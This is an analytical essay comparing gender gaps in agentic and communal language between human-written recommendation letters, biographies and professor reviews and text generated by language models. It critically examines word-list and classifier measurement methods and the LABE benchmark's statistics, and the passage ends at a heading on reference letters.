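# Gender gaps in agentic language: how language models compare with human writers, and what the gaps do

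## Agentic and communal language, and how people use it for men and women

Agentic language presents a person as achieving, leading, deciding or acting independently. Communal language presents a person as warm, helpful, cooperative or concerned with others. A manager could use either to praise an employee called Reyes. An agentic version might read, "Reyes took over the warehouse move in March, set the schedule and finished two weeks early. When the main supplier pulled out, Reyes found another within a day." A communal version might read, "Reyes helped everyone through the warehouse move and kept spirits up when the main supplier pulled out. New staff go to Reyes first, because Reyes always makes time for them." Both versions are favourable and both could be true, but the agentic one gives a reader more evidence for judging whether Reyes could run the next project.

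Researchers have long asked whether people use agentic language more often for men and communal language more often for women. More recently, they have asked the same about large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and which many people now use to draft letters and reviews. Several teams have reported a larger gap between descriptions of men and women in the models' text than in human writing. To judge that comparison, we need to know roughly how large the gap is in human writing, and the evidence on that is patchier than papers on language models tend to suggest.

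### Agency, communion and social roles

*Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, a comparison of software that checks the wording of job advertisements, traces the terms "agentic" and "communal" to the psychologist David Bakan, who saw two basic themes in human life: agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, and communion, the pursuit of relationships with others. Psychologists often call the pair the "Big Two" because they treat them as basic dimensions on which people judge themselves and each other. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so those who study texts tend to work from examples of behaviour. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2022) list speaking assertively, influencing others and initiating tasks as agentic behaviour in the workplace. Their communal list has helping others, caring about their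 welfare, maintaining relationships and accepting direction, though praise for accepting direction suits a junior colleague better than a candidate for head of department.

The psychologist Alice Eagly's social role theory suggests why people link agency to men and communion to women. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain bias in letters. According to the theory, where men hold more positions of authority and women do more of the caring, people mostly see men giving orders and women looking after others. They attribute this behaviour to men's and women's character rather than to their roles, and so come to expect men to be assertive and decisive and women to be kind and unselfish. Because people also connect achievement with agency, the stereotype favours men where achievement matters most.

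The theory explains why people hold the stereotype, but texts about men and women may differ for other reasons. The men and women may have done different work or asked different people to write for them. The theory also suggests that the stereotype should be weaker in fields where men and women hold similar roles, which researchers can check.

### Agency level and agency gap

A text's agency level is the share of its sentences, or words, that are agentic, whoever the text is about. The agency gap, which is easily confused with it, is the agency level of texts about men minus that of texts about women. In the invented example below, two managers each write ten letters for men and ten for women. Every letter has ten sentences.

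| | Agentic sentences in letters for men | Agentic sentences in letters for women | Agency level, all letters | Agency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 72 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 70% | 4 percentage points |
| Manager B | 45 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 35% | 20 percentage points |

Manager A's letters have twice the agency level of Manager B's and a fifth of the gender gap. Manager A's letters for women are more agentic than Manager B's letters for men.

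The two quantities can also rise together. Suppose Manager B starts using a writing assistant, and the agentic share rises to 80% in letters for men and 50% in letters for women. The share for women has doubled, but the gap has also grown, from 20 points to 30. An employer who judges each letter against a fixed standard will think better of the women, but one who ranks applicants against one another may think worse of them, because the agentic share rose more in the men's letters.

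### What people write in recommendation letters

Most of the evidence on human writing comes from recommendation letters, though Wan and Chang have also scored human-written biographies and reviews of professors for a benchmark of model text. An early and influential study, Trix and Psenka's *Exploring the color of glass* (2003), examined 312 letters for people hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 222 were for men, 89 for women and one for a couple. Men wrote 85% of the letters. The words "accomplishment" or "achievement" appeared in 13% of the letters for men and 3% of those for women. "Compassionate", or a phrase about relating well to patients and staff, appeared in 16% of the letters for women and 4% of those for men.

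Other differences had more to do with how much support the writer gave than with agency. Trix and Psenka classed 15% of letters for women and 6% of letters for men as "minimal assurance", meaning the writer left out a basic element such as any detail of the applicant's record. They found at least one "doubt raiser" (a hedge, faint praise or an irrelevant remark) in 24% of letters for women and 12% of letters for men. One example was "She worked hard on projects that she accepted." Letters averaged 253 words for men and 227 for women. The two groups were close on some measures. What the field calls standout words, such as "outstanding" and "superb", appeared in 63% of letters for women and 58% of letters for men, although writers repeated them more often for men.

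The counts are small, since 24% of 89 letters is about 21 letters. Trix and Psenka also drew up some of their word lists while reading the letters they later counted. Their list of "grindstone" adjectives, such as "hardworking" and "diligent", came from the women's letters, so some excess for women (34% of letters against 23% for men) was likely. The school released letters for successful applicants only, and nobody compared the applicants' records. Trix and Psenka ask whether the women had done less research.

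Later work looked at agency and communion. *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) reported that letter writers described women as more communal and less agentic than men. *Gender bias in reference letters for residency and academic medicine* (Khan, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of medical studies available by July 2020, found 16 studies covering 12,738 letters for 7,074 applicants, of whom 32% were women. Of 11 studies on gendered adjectives, seven found a significant difference, and in six of those seven the writers used more communal adjectives for women and more agentic ones for men. This count gives small studies the same weight as large ones and does not show how big the typical difference is.

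Studies also categorize words differently. Khan and colleagues list "exceptional" as an agentic adjective, while Trix and Psenka count it as a standout word. Trix and Psenka count "conscientious" as a grindstone word, but Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) count it as communal in *What's in a Name?*, which tests ChatGPT using a word list from a review of residency letters. Two teams could therefore read the same letters and disagree about the gap.

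### Larger samples and other fields

Bernstein and colleagues compared 2,206 recommendation letters for academic jobs, collected between 2011 and 2017. Of these, 1,161 were in experimental particle physics, where about 15% of faculty are women, and 1,045 were in psychology and sociology, where about 60% are. They expected more bias in physics, as social role theory would suggest. Using counts of words from fixed lists, they found that neither male nor female writers in either discipline described men as more agentic or women as more communal. Most of the statistically significant differences amounted to about one word in a 1,000-word letter. For instance, male physicists used slightly more grindstone words about women. The share of physics letters that used the word "brilliant" was also nearly three times as large for women as for men.

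The null result is firmer for the social sciences, with 605 letters for women and 440 for men, than for physics, where only 39 of the candidates were women. It also depends on which word lists are used. An earlier version of the work, *Novel Measures Reveal Subtle Gender Bias in Academic Job Recommendations* (2021), searched the letters for any term of endorsement that writers used more for one sex. In physics, nine of the 11 such terms favoured men, among them "creative" and "innovative". In social science, 12 of 16 favoured women, including strongly agentic references to leadership, ambition and initiative. The fields therefore did differ when the researchers looked beyond ready-made lists, but the pattern in social science ran against the stereotype.

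Their data also show how a gap can arise even when no individual writer treats men and women differently. In social science, women used more communal words than men did, and they used them equally for male and female candidates. But men wrote 68% of the letters for male candidates and only 49% of the letters for female candidates. When the letters are pooled, those for women will therefore contain more communal words because women wrote a larger share of them. The effect is small here. Female writers used roughly 0.9 more communal words per 1,000, and the share of female writers differed by 19 percentage points, which comes to less than a fifth of a word per letter. The effect could be larger in a corpus where men's and women's writing differs more. *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions* (2024) also found that the language features linked to decisions were more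 strongly related to the letter's writer than to the candidate.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare letters by the same writer. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, used 11,846 letters for 3,721 economists who applied to one British department between 2017 and 2021. They focused on the end of each letter, where the referee sums up the candidate. They listed words for six themes, including ability, standout, grindstone and research terms, and checked the lists by asking academic economists to sort the words. Referees used more grindstone terms for women, by 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations depending on the comparison. If such scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 would place the average letter for a woman at about the 55th percentile of letters for men. Referees used slightly fewer research terms for women. In the main analysis,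 standout and ability terms did not differ significantly.

Eberhardt and colleagues still detected the differences when they looked only at referees who had written for both men and women. The grindstone difference was somewhat larger among referees from countries with more traditional views of gender, as social role theory would predict, but the increase was not significant. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, also report that women on the academic job market get more grindstone letters and fewer letters that stress ability. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda are three of that paper's five authors, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

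How far this bears on agency is debatable, because diligence is neither leadership nor warmth. Eberhardt and colleagues also used an algorithm to find the words that best predicted a candidate's sex. "Nice" and "pleasant" predicted women, which fits the communal stereotype, but so did "driven" and "determined", which many readers would call agentic. "Creative" predicted men. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) found more similarities than differences between letters for men and women in a sample of 886 letters for chemistry applicants, only 42 of whom were women.

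In computing, another field with many more men than women, women came out ahead on different measures. Zhao and colleagues studied 3,868 letters for applicants to master's programmes in computer science and data science at Fordham University in New York. Research assistants scored each letter's positivity from 0 to 3, and letters for women averaged 1.44 against 1.29 for men, which the researchers report as an 11% difference. Letters for women were also 7% more specific and 4% longer, although among applicants from India, men had the longer letters. The positivity difference was larger among female referees (16%) than male ones (10%), which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that gender itself affected the letters. But applicants choose their referees, and women on the data science programme also earned higher grades than men, so some of the extra praise may have been deserved. The study did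 not count agentic or communal words, and a very positive letter can still be entirely communal.

Findings in medicine, the setting of much of this research, are also mixed. Zhao and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that letters for surgical residencies (training posts after medical school) showed the usual pattern, and that letters for urology residencies referred more to drive, work and power when the applicant was a man. But among 735 applicants for radiology training at Duke University, women received more agentic descriptions than men. In orthopaedics, Lipa, Greene and colleagues (2021) expected differences in length and language, but concluded in *Current Orthopaedic Residency Letters of Recommendation Are Not Biased by Gender* that there was no such bias. Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues, in their systematic review of orthopaedic letters, *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial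 Bias, and Score Inflation*, call the earlier findings "disparate and inconsistent".

*Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* compared 192 neurology letters for men with 239 for women and found no significant gender difference in its main analysis. In a breakdown by the writer's academic rank, full professors used more gendered language for men than for women. This was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

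Much larger collections of letters exist for school leavers. In *Inequity and College Applications*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed the length and topics of over 600,000 letters from American school counsellors. They found large raw differences between nearly all the demographic groups they compared, but these changed drastically with the choice of controls and comparison group. They also describe an earlier study by Kim of teachers' letters for 1.6 million students, which found that topics varied a good deal between groups but positivity was generally very consistent. Neither study counted agentic and communal words, but they show that a larger sample is not enough to settle the question, because the results also depend on which students a researcher treats as comparable.

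Papers on language models often overlook this variety. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, describe gendered wording in medical letters as a particularly consistent finding across specialties. The expected pattern is more common than its reverse, but null results are frequent, and the differences are small in the larger academic samples. A model's agency gap can therefore look wide or ordinary depending on which human letters a researcher compares it with.

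### How a language model produces a letter

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a sequence. When Kaplan and colleagues tested ChatGPT, it ran on GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on text that included web pages, books and Wikipedia. Developers usually train such a model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its output, so that it follows requests. A user then types a prompt, perhaps asking for a recommendation letter for an accountant named Maria. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the letter is complete. Maria's name stays in the text throughout, so if women's names appeared near "warm" more often than near "decisive" in the training text, her name can make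 "warm" a little more probable each time a describing word is due. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different letters, and researchers need many letters for each group to estimate a gap. If the prompt gives only Maria's name, age and occupation, the model has to make up her accomplishments, whereas a prompt that includes her biography supplies facts for the letter.

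## How agency in a text is measured

Comparing texts about men and women takes hundreds or thousands of documents, too many for people to label sentence by sentence, so researchers use software. Most studies of human-written letters count words from fixed lists. Some recent studies of language models instead train a classifier, a model that labels each sentence agentic or communal. The two methods can give different results for the same text, and the size of the measured gap also depends on the formula used to calculate it.

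### Counting words from lists

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a widely used program for counting words. According to *How It Works*, a guide on LIWC's website, the program compares each word in a text with dictionaries of words for psychological categories and reports the matches for each category as a percentage of all words. A 1,000-word speech with ten words from the "affiliation" dictionary, such as "community" and "together", scores 1.0% for affiliation. LIWC-22, released in 2022, has over 100 dictionaries, and researchers can add their own. Many dictionary entries are word stems marked with an asterisk, so "ambitio*" matches both "ambition" and "ambitious".

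In *Gender and letters of recommendation for academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin added their own word lists to LIWC and ran it on 624 letters for 194 applicants for psychology posts at an American university. Their agentic list included "assertive", "ambitious" and "independent", and their communal list included "kind", "helpful" and "tactful". On average, agentic adjectives made up 0.81% of the words in a letter and communal ones 0.69%. The researchers also tried a broader agentic index built from three of LIWC's own dictionaries, which included words such as "earn", "do", "know" and "think" and covered 7.42% of the words. Letters for men scored higher on the agentic adjectives, but the broader index showed no significant difference between men and women, so the evidence of an agency gap depends on which measure is used.

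Short lists also miss a lot. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of letters written by ChatGPT, used ten agentic entries (among them "confiden*", "dominan*" and "outspoken") and twelve communal ones (among them "help", "warm" and "caring"). None of the 22 appears in "When the main supplier pulled out, Reyes found another within a day", the line from the invented reference that best shows Reyes acting independently, or in "New staff go to Reyes first, because Reyes always makes time for them". *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) introduces LABE (Language Agency Bias Evaluation), a benchmark of model-written biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. The paper gives a similar example, a pair of generated biographies that plainly differ in agency but contain no listed agentic or communal words.

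Lists can count the wrong words too. A list of communal words that includes "kind" would count it in "She is the kind of manager who takes charge". Schmader and colleagues' list of words for diligence included "work*", which would also match "workshop". LIWC's makers accept that the program is crude. Their example is "mad", which is in the anger dictionary but can express joy, as in "he's mad for her". They argue that such errors seldom matter in a long text, because a happy author will use plenty of other happy words, and they advise scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words. This argument is weaker for rare categories. If agentic adjectives make up 0.81% of words, a 250-word letter contains about two, so one mistake changes its score by about half.

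In *The big two dictionaries*, Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) built better word lists for agency and communion, for use in LIWC, and found that the scores corresponded with people's own ratings. With a list, anyone can also look up which words produced a score, which is much harder with a classifier.

### Training a classifier

Wan and Chang wanted a tool that would catch sentences like the one about the supplier. They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences and dropped the first two and the last of each biography, which mostly give birth dates and current status. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite every remaining sentence twice, once as agentic and once as communal. The prompt defined agentic language as more "achievement-oriented" and communal language as more "social or service-oriented", and gave one example of each. In an invented example, "She taught at the school for six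 years" might become "She drove up results at the school for six years" and "She supported pupils at the school for six years".

Pairing the versions helps keep the classifier from treating "she" as a sign of communal language. Each biography contributes to both labels, so "she" should appear about as often in agentic sentences as in communal ones. A classifier trained on real letters might learn to associate "she" with communal language, and would then report a gender gap even when men and women were described in equally agentic terms.

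Two native English speakers labelled each rewritten sentence agentic, communal or neutral. The version the prompt had asked for counted as a third vote, and the majority label was final, so a sentence kept its original label whenever at least one annotator agreed with it. A third person settled the few cases in which all three labels differed. After Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences, 3,724 remained, 1,914 of them agentic and 1,810 communal.

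Wan and Chang used 2,979 of these sentences to fine-tune BERT, a small language model with 109 million parameters, and kept another 372 for validation and 373 for the final test. BERT assigns each sentence a probability for each label, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct label more probable. They trained it on the 2,979 sentences ten times. The table shows how their classifier and three older methods scored on the test set, along with the score for answering "agentic" every time, calculated from the 199 test sentences that are agentic.

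| Method | Correct labels on the test set |
|---|---|
| Word lists | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier (positive or negative) | 52.28% |
| Answering "agentic" every time | 53.35% |
| Wan and colleagues' 2023 classifier | 66.49% |
| Wan and Chang's classifier | 91.69% |

The new classifier got about 31 sentences wrong and is clearly the best of the group on this kind of text. The sentiment classifier predictably did poorly, since most praise is positive whether it is agentic or communal.

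The word lists scored 46.65%, exactly what one would get by labelling every sentence communal, since 174 of the 373 test sentences are communal. The other accuracy statistics that Wan and Chang report for the method fit this explanation too. The lists probably matched so few words that nearly every sentence received a default label, in which case the score measures only the default. The test items were also single sentences, mostly shorter than the texts LIWC's makers recommend. And the lists came from *To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022), which uses "agency" to mean how active a verb makes someone look. In its example, a person who "chooses" their future has high agency and one who "accepts" it has low agency. This differs from the contrast between agentic and communal, because a nurse who comforts a patient is both active and communal. The test shows that these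 lists failed at this task, not that word lists fail in general.

Wan and Chang applied their classifier to student reviews and human-written biographies, but they measured its accuracy only on biographical text paraphrased by ChatGPT. Wan and colleagues had built the 2023 classifier in much the same way, by having ChatGPT rewrite online biographies as agentic or communal and training BERT on around 600 samples. That classifier scored about 90% on its own test set but 66.49% on Wan and Chang's, even though both sets consist of biographical text paraphrased by ChatGPT. Accuracy could fall at least as far on student reviews, which are less like the training text.

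The paraphrases are probably easier to label than ordinary prose, because GPT-3.5 wrote each one to be agentic or communal. Wan and Chang report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They calculated it on the finished dataset, which leaves out ambiguous cases, and counted the style requested in the prompt as a third rater. Agreement was much lower in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), where three expert psychologists judged how well software had picked out the parts of 200 texts that carried agentic meaning. On a similar scale, one pair of experts agreed at 0.63 to 0.66 and the other two pairs at only 0.21 to 0.30. Their task was harder because they had to locate the agency within a text, but the low agreement suggests that experts do not always see agency in the same words.

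Differences between professions give some indirect evidence that the classifier works on human writing, though they are better evidence that it can rank levels of agency than that it measures gender gaps correctly. In the human-written biographies, it labelled about 74% of sentences about surgeons agentic, against 55% for psychologists and 48% for nurses, which is roughly the order one would expect. The widest gender differences were among pastors, architects and software engineers, all male-dominated professions, and Wan and Chang take it as a sign that the tool captures real bias. But yoga teachers had the fourth-widest difference, well ahead of surgeons, and the classifier rated female painters far more agentic than male ones.

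### From labels to a gap

Once every sentence has a label, Wan and Chang calculate a ratio gap for each group. If A is the percentage of agentic sentences in the texts about a group and C is the percentage of communal ones, then:

G = A − C

Despite its name, G is a difference between two percentages. It runs from −100, when every sentence is communal, to 100, when every sentence is agentic. The gender difference is the ratio gap for men minus the ratio gap for women:

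D = G(men) − G(women)

The classifier has only two labels, so C is always 100 − A, and G equals 2A − 100. Putting this into the second formula gives:

D = 2 × [A(men) − A(women)]

D is therefore twice the agency gap. In the human-written biographies, 68.87% of sentences about men and 63.81% of sentences about women were agentic. The agency gap is 5.06 percentage points, or about one sentence in 20, while D is 10.12. The doubling applies equally to people and models, so it does not affect which has the wider gap. But anyone who reads D as the difference in the share of agentic sentences will think the gap is twice its real size.

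The benchmark's main score goes a step further and takes the variance of G across groups. With only men and women, each group's G lies half of D away from their average. The sample variance adds the squares of these distances and divides by the number of groups minus one, which here is one:

V = (D/2)² + (D/2)² = D²/2

Squaring exaggerates the contrast between models. In professor reviews, the gender difference (D) was 11.51 for Meta's Llama 3 and 6.57 for ChatGPT, a ratio of 1.75. Their variance scores were 68.31 and 22.25, a ratio of 3.07. (Both scores are slightly above D²/2, probably because Wan and Chang averaged results over three runs.) The variance also does not show which gender a model favours, since a ten-point difference in favour of women would give the same score as a ten-point difference in favour of men.

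The variance score causes another problem when Wan and Chang compare gender bias with "intersectional" bias, the variance across all eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups. If the effects of gender and race simply added together, with no extra penalty for Black women, the eight-group variance would be four-sevenths of the gender variance plus six-sevenths of the racial variance. For ChatGPT's biographies, which score 38.06 for gender and 47.79 for race, that sum is 62.7. The reported intersectional score is 66.31. The separate gender and racial differences would produce nearly all of it, so the fact that it exceeds the gender score is weak evidence of a distinct intersectional effect.

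### Errors in the level and errors in the gap

A classifier can get the overall level almost right and the gap badly wrong. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, explain why with an example from their own field, the detection of values such as security or achievement in news and party manifestos. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier finds half of them and also flags 5% of the sentences that lack the value. It will report 11.3% for manifestos and 7.7% for news. The average of the two is nearly right, at 9.5% instead of 10%, but the gap has shrunk from 8 points to 3.6. When error rates are the same in both groups, the rule is:

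measured gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true gap

For agency, the true positive rate is the share of agentic sentences that the classifier labels agentic, and the false positive rate is the share of communal sentences that it labels agentic. If the classifier is 91.69% accurate on both kinds of sentence, the multiplier is 0.917 − 0.083, or about 0.83, and it would measure a true agency gap of 10 points as 8.3 points. With an accuracy of 66.49%, the older classifier's figure on unfamiliar text, it would measure the same gap as 3.3 points.

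The classifier learned from GPT-3.5's prose, so it may well label model-written text more accurately than human text, which could bias the comparison between people and models. Suppose the true agency gap is 6 points in both, and the classifier's accuracy is 92% on model text and 75% on human text. The measured gaps would be 5 points for the model and 3 for people, so the model would look more biased than people even though the two are equally biased. Whether the real accuracies differ this much is unknown, because Wan and Chang did not test the classifier on human sentences.

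Errors that depend on the person's gender are more serious, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 60% of sentences are agentic in texts about both men and women, but the classifier recognises 92% of the agentic sentences about men and only 87% of those about women. It would report an agency gap of 3 points, or a D of 6. The paired paraphrases make this less likely, but BERT may have picked up stereotypes from the ordinary text it learned from before Wan and Chang trained it. One could check by swapping the names and pronouns in a set of letters and scoring them again. Yeste and Rosso found that unequal errors can exaggerate a difference between groups of texts or reverse it. Expert labels put one value, the appeal of novelty and excitement, 4.8 points higher in manifestos than in news. Their main classifier put it 8.5 points higher, and a language model they prompted to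 do the labelling put it 3.2 points lower.

The lack of a neutral label mostly affects the level. Letters and reviews contain many sentences such as "Please contact me for more information", which the classifier must label agentic or communal. If texts about men and women contain the same share of these sentences and the classifier treats them alike, the level changes but D stays the same. Neutral sentences may have raised the level in the human-written professor reviews. The classifier labelled about 78% of their sentences agentic, more than in the surgeons' biographies, but students are unlikely to describe their lecturers as more commanding than surgeons. Remarks about exams and grading, which are neither agentic nor communal, were probably labelled agentic.

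Neutral sentences can also distort the gap if one group's texts contain more of them. Suppose the descriptive sentences split evenly between agentic and communal for both groups, but 30% of all sentences about men are neutral and only 20% of those about women. If the classifier calls every neutral sentence agentic, it will label 65% of the sentences about men agentic and 60% of those about women, so D will be 10 instead of 0.

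The definition given to the annotators can affect both the measured level of agency and the measured gender gap. "Achievement-oriented" clearly covers prizes and promotions, but less clearly covers decisions and independence. Texts that list accomplishments, such as biographies, will tend to score high on agency for that reason alone. The measured gap will be wrong if texts about men and women show different kinds of agency. For example, if writers credit women with as many prizes as men but describe only the men as making decisions, a classifier built on this definition could miss the difference.

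Some of these problems have known remedies. *BERTAgent* (Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained on texts that people had rated for agency. Its scores can be positive or negative, so a neutral phrase can score near zero. In the examples published with the software, "hard working individual" scores 0.44 and "hardly working individual" −0.57, while a politician who "will lead us" scores 0.58 and a car that runs on petrol with lead scores −0.03. BERTAgent doesn't measure communion, so it could not directly replace the ratio gap. For any classifier, Yeste and Rosso recommend having people label some documents from every group being compared, then using the classifier's errors on those documents to correct each group's estimate. On their data, this detected 86% of the significant differences between languages, against 49% for simple counts, and about 20 labelled documents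 per group were enough to improve on counts for the clearest differences. For LABE, the groups would be human and model texts about men and about women, with separate samples for biographies, reviews and letters.

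## The direct comparison of model text with human text

The claim that language models widen the agency gap rests mainly on LABE, the benchmark that Wan and Chang built around their classifier. In the version they presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025, they conclude that model text tends to show "greater gender bias than human-written texts". Their results leave little doubt that the three models they tested used more agentic language about men than about women. The evidence that this gap is wider than in human writing is much weaker. In biographies, the gap is roughly the same for people and models. In reviews of professors, the models' gap is wider, but the human figure is unreliable. The reference letters can't be used to compare models with people, because language models wrote both sets of letters.

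### What LABE compares

LABE has 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. A typical one reads, "Generate a detailed reference letter for Keisha, a 40 year old Black female chef." The biography and letter prompts combine 12 occupations, five ages and 40 first names, with five names for each of two genders in each of four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Most of the occupations are in entertainment or the arts, such as actor, dancer and podcaster. The review prompts combine the same names with 15 university departments. Wan and Chang got the names by asking ChatGPT for popular ones in each group.

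They gave the prompts to GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and to two smaller models that anyone can download, Mistral's Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe models far less advanced than those in use in late 2026. The prompts contain no facts about the person's career, so the letters are "letters without context".

For human text, Wan and Chang took 6,720 biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, 120 for each gender in each of 28 professions. They also took 2,516 student reviews of lecturers from the website RateMyProfessors. They found no large public collection of human-written reference letters, so they used letters that language models had written for an earlier study from prompts containing a paragraph of biography.

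The table gives the gender difference D, which is twice the agency gap in percentage points.

| Text | Comparison text | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.12 (people) | 8.49 | 10.87 | 8.51 |
| Professor reviews | 1.86 (people) | 6.57 | 8.14 | 11.51 |
| Reference letters | 4.64 (models given a biography) | 9.33 | 10.84 | 9.44 |

The gender gap in the models' text seems reliable. Wan and Chang also split the results by race, which gives 36 comparisons between men and women (three models, three kinds of text, four racial groups). Texts about men scored higher on agency in all 36. Chance would almost never produce that result, but a classifier slightly worse at recognising agency in sentences about women could.

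### Overall agency is lower in the models' texts

The percentage of agentic sentences, shown in the table, varies far more between human writers and models than between men and women.

| Writer | Biographies of men | Biographies of women | Reviews of men | Reviews of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.9% | 63.8% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| ChatGPT | 42.5% | 38.3% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Mistral | 57.9% | 52.5% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
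| Llama 3 | 56.3% | 52.0% | 41.4% | 35.7% |

The human biographies of women are more agentic than any model's biographies of men. ChatGPT's biographies of women are 25.5 percentage points less agentic than the human ones, a gap about six times the 4.2-point gap between its biographies of men and women. On these numbers, someone worried about how agentic a woman's biography sounds has more reason to worry about the model's general style than about its treatment of women in particular.

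The levels of agentic language are also hard to compare directly. The classifier probably labels many neutral remarks in student reviews agentic, which raises the human figure. The texts also serve different purposes. Wan and Chang print a ChatGPT review of an invented accounting professor called Carmen that reads like a thank-you note. In it, she explains things clearly, is always available for extra help and makes everyone feel welcome. Real students also complain and warn each other about the exams. The classifier labelled 44% of the sentences in Carmen's review agentic.

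### Biographies

In biographies, Mistral's D is higher than the human figure, and the other two models' are lower. The three models average 9.29, compared with 10.12 for humans. Yet Wan and Chang state in a figure caption that models show greater bias than humans on all types of text. Their discussion says, more carefully, that a model has the highest figure for each type of text. That is true, but it compares the highest of three models with a single human figure. If people and all three models had the same true gap, and random error affected the four figures equally, a model would still have the highest figure three times in four.

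Wan and Chang give no confidence intervals or significance tests for these differences, but a rough estimate is possible by assuming that the agentic share has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across human biographies, which is plausible for texts of a few sentences. With 3,360 biographies for each gender, the 95% margin of error on the human D would then be about 3 points either way. All three models fall within that margin, even before allowing for error in their own figures.

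Mistral's lead over the human biographies also depends on the scale. The human biographies have 2.21 agentic sentences for every communal one in texts about men and 1.76 in texts about women, so the men's ratio is 1.25 times the women's. Mistral's ratios are 1.38 and 1.10, which again differ by a factor of 1.25. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT and Llama 3 is 1.19. Neither scale is the correct one, but because Mistral's lead disappears when the ratios are compared, it is weak evidence that Mistral's gender gap is larger than the human one.

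The two sets of biographies also cover different jobs. Only the occupations comedian and model appear in both the 12 prompted occupations and the 28 human professions, which include dentists, surgeons, accountants and paralegals. A closer match might use only the nine human professions in the arts and entertainment: comedian, rapper, filmmaker, painter, model, DJ, composer, poet and photographer. Their average D is 6.9, which is below all three language models and would support the headline. But painters lower that average considerably because the classifier rated female painters much more agentic than male ones. Without painters, the average is 10.0, again above ChatGPT and Llama 3. Because removing one profession changes the result this much, the comparison cannot settle whether people or language models have the wider gap.

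The human biographies come from *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of 397,340 short biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, although Wan and Chang describe it as a set of Wikipedia biographies. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues searched for lines that opened with a name and a phrase such as "is a nurse". The median length was 72 tokens. They observe that people typically write such biographies about themselves, in the third person, or have someone they know do it, but the researchers could not confirm who wrote each one.

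Many of the human biographies are therefore probably self-descriptions, like those on a dentist's or photographer's website. That would help explain why they are so agentic, since people use these pages to advertise their achievements. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on LinkedIn which found that women were more modest than men about their accomplishments. If the same happens on personal websites, part of the human gap of 10.12 reflects how men and women present themselves, so the gap is a poor guide to how one person would describe another. Wikipedia biographies, which editors write about other people, would have been closer to the model's task.

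### Professor reviews

The reviews are the best evidence that the models have a wider gender gap than human writers. All three models have a wider gap than the students, and Llama 3's is about six times as wide. The models' gaps are also wider when measured as ratios. The men's ratio of agentic to communal sentences is 1.06 times the women's in the human reviews, compared with 1.16 to 1.28 times in the models' reviews.

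These comparisons, however, depend on a human figure from a small and uneven sample. Only 447 of the 2,516 reviews are about women. If the standard deviation between texts is 30 points, as assumed before, the margin of error on the human D would be about 6 points, for a range of roughly −4 to 8. ChatGPT's 6.57 is inside that range, Mistral's 8.14 is at its edge, and only Llama 3's 11.51 is clearly outside. The margin would be wider still if many of the reviews concern the same few professors. The three comparisons also aren't independent, because they all use the same human figure. If it is too low by chance, all three are off in the same direction.

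The breakdown by department shows that the figure is unstable. Wan and Chang dropped departments with fewer than ten reviews for either gender, but some of the remaining groups were still very small.

| Department | Reviews of women | Reviews of men | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 20 | 42 | 43.91 |
| Sociology | 19 | 111 | 26.35 |
| Chemistry | 23 | 114 | 12.18 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 333 | 0.09 |
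| English | 75 | 528 | −1.59 |
| Economics | 10 | 58 | −18.99 |
| Fine arts | 35 | 80 | −20.77 |

In six of the 15 departments, the reviews of women were more agentic than those of men. Wan and Chang point out that the departments with the largest gaps in favour of men, accounting, sociology and chemistry, are all male-dominated. But so are economics and computer science, where the reviews of women were more agentic. Economics has ten reviews of women, which gives a margin of error of around 40 points, so neither its result nor accounting's is reliable enough to need an explanation.

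The human result also depends on how departments are weighted. English and mathematics, which both have differences near zero, account for 40% of the human reviews, whereas the models wrote the same number of reviews for every department. Weighting departments equally in the human data would raise the human D from 1.86 to about 3.8, which is still below all three models. Most of that increase comes from accounting. With equal weights but without accounting, the human D would be about 1. The gap is probably smaller in the human reviews than in the models' reviews, but this sample is not enough to estimate precisely how much smaller.

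### Reference letters

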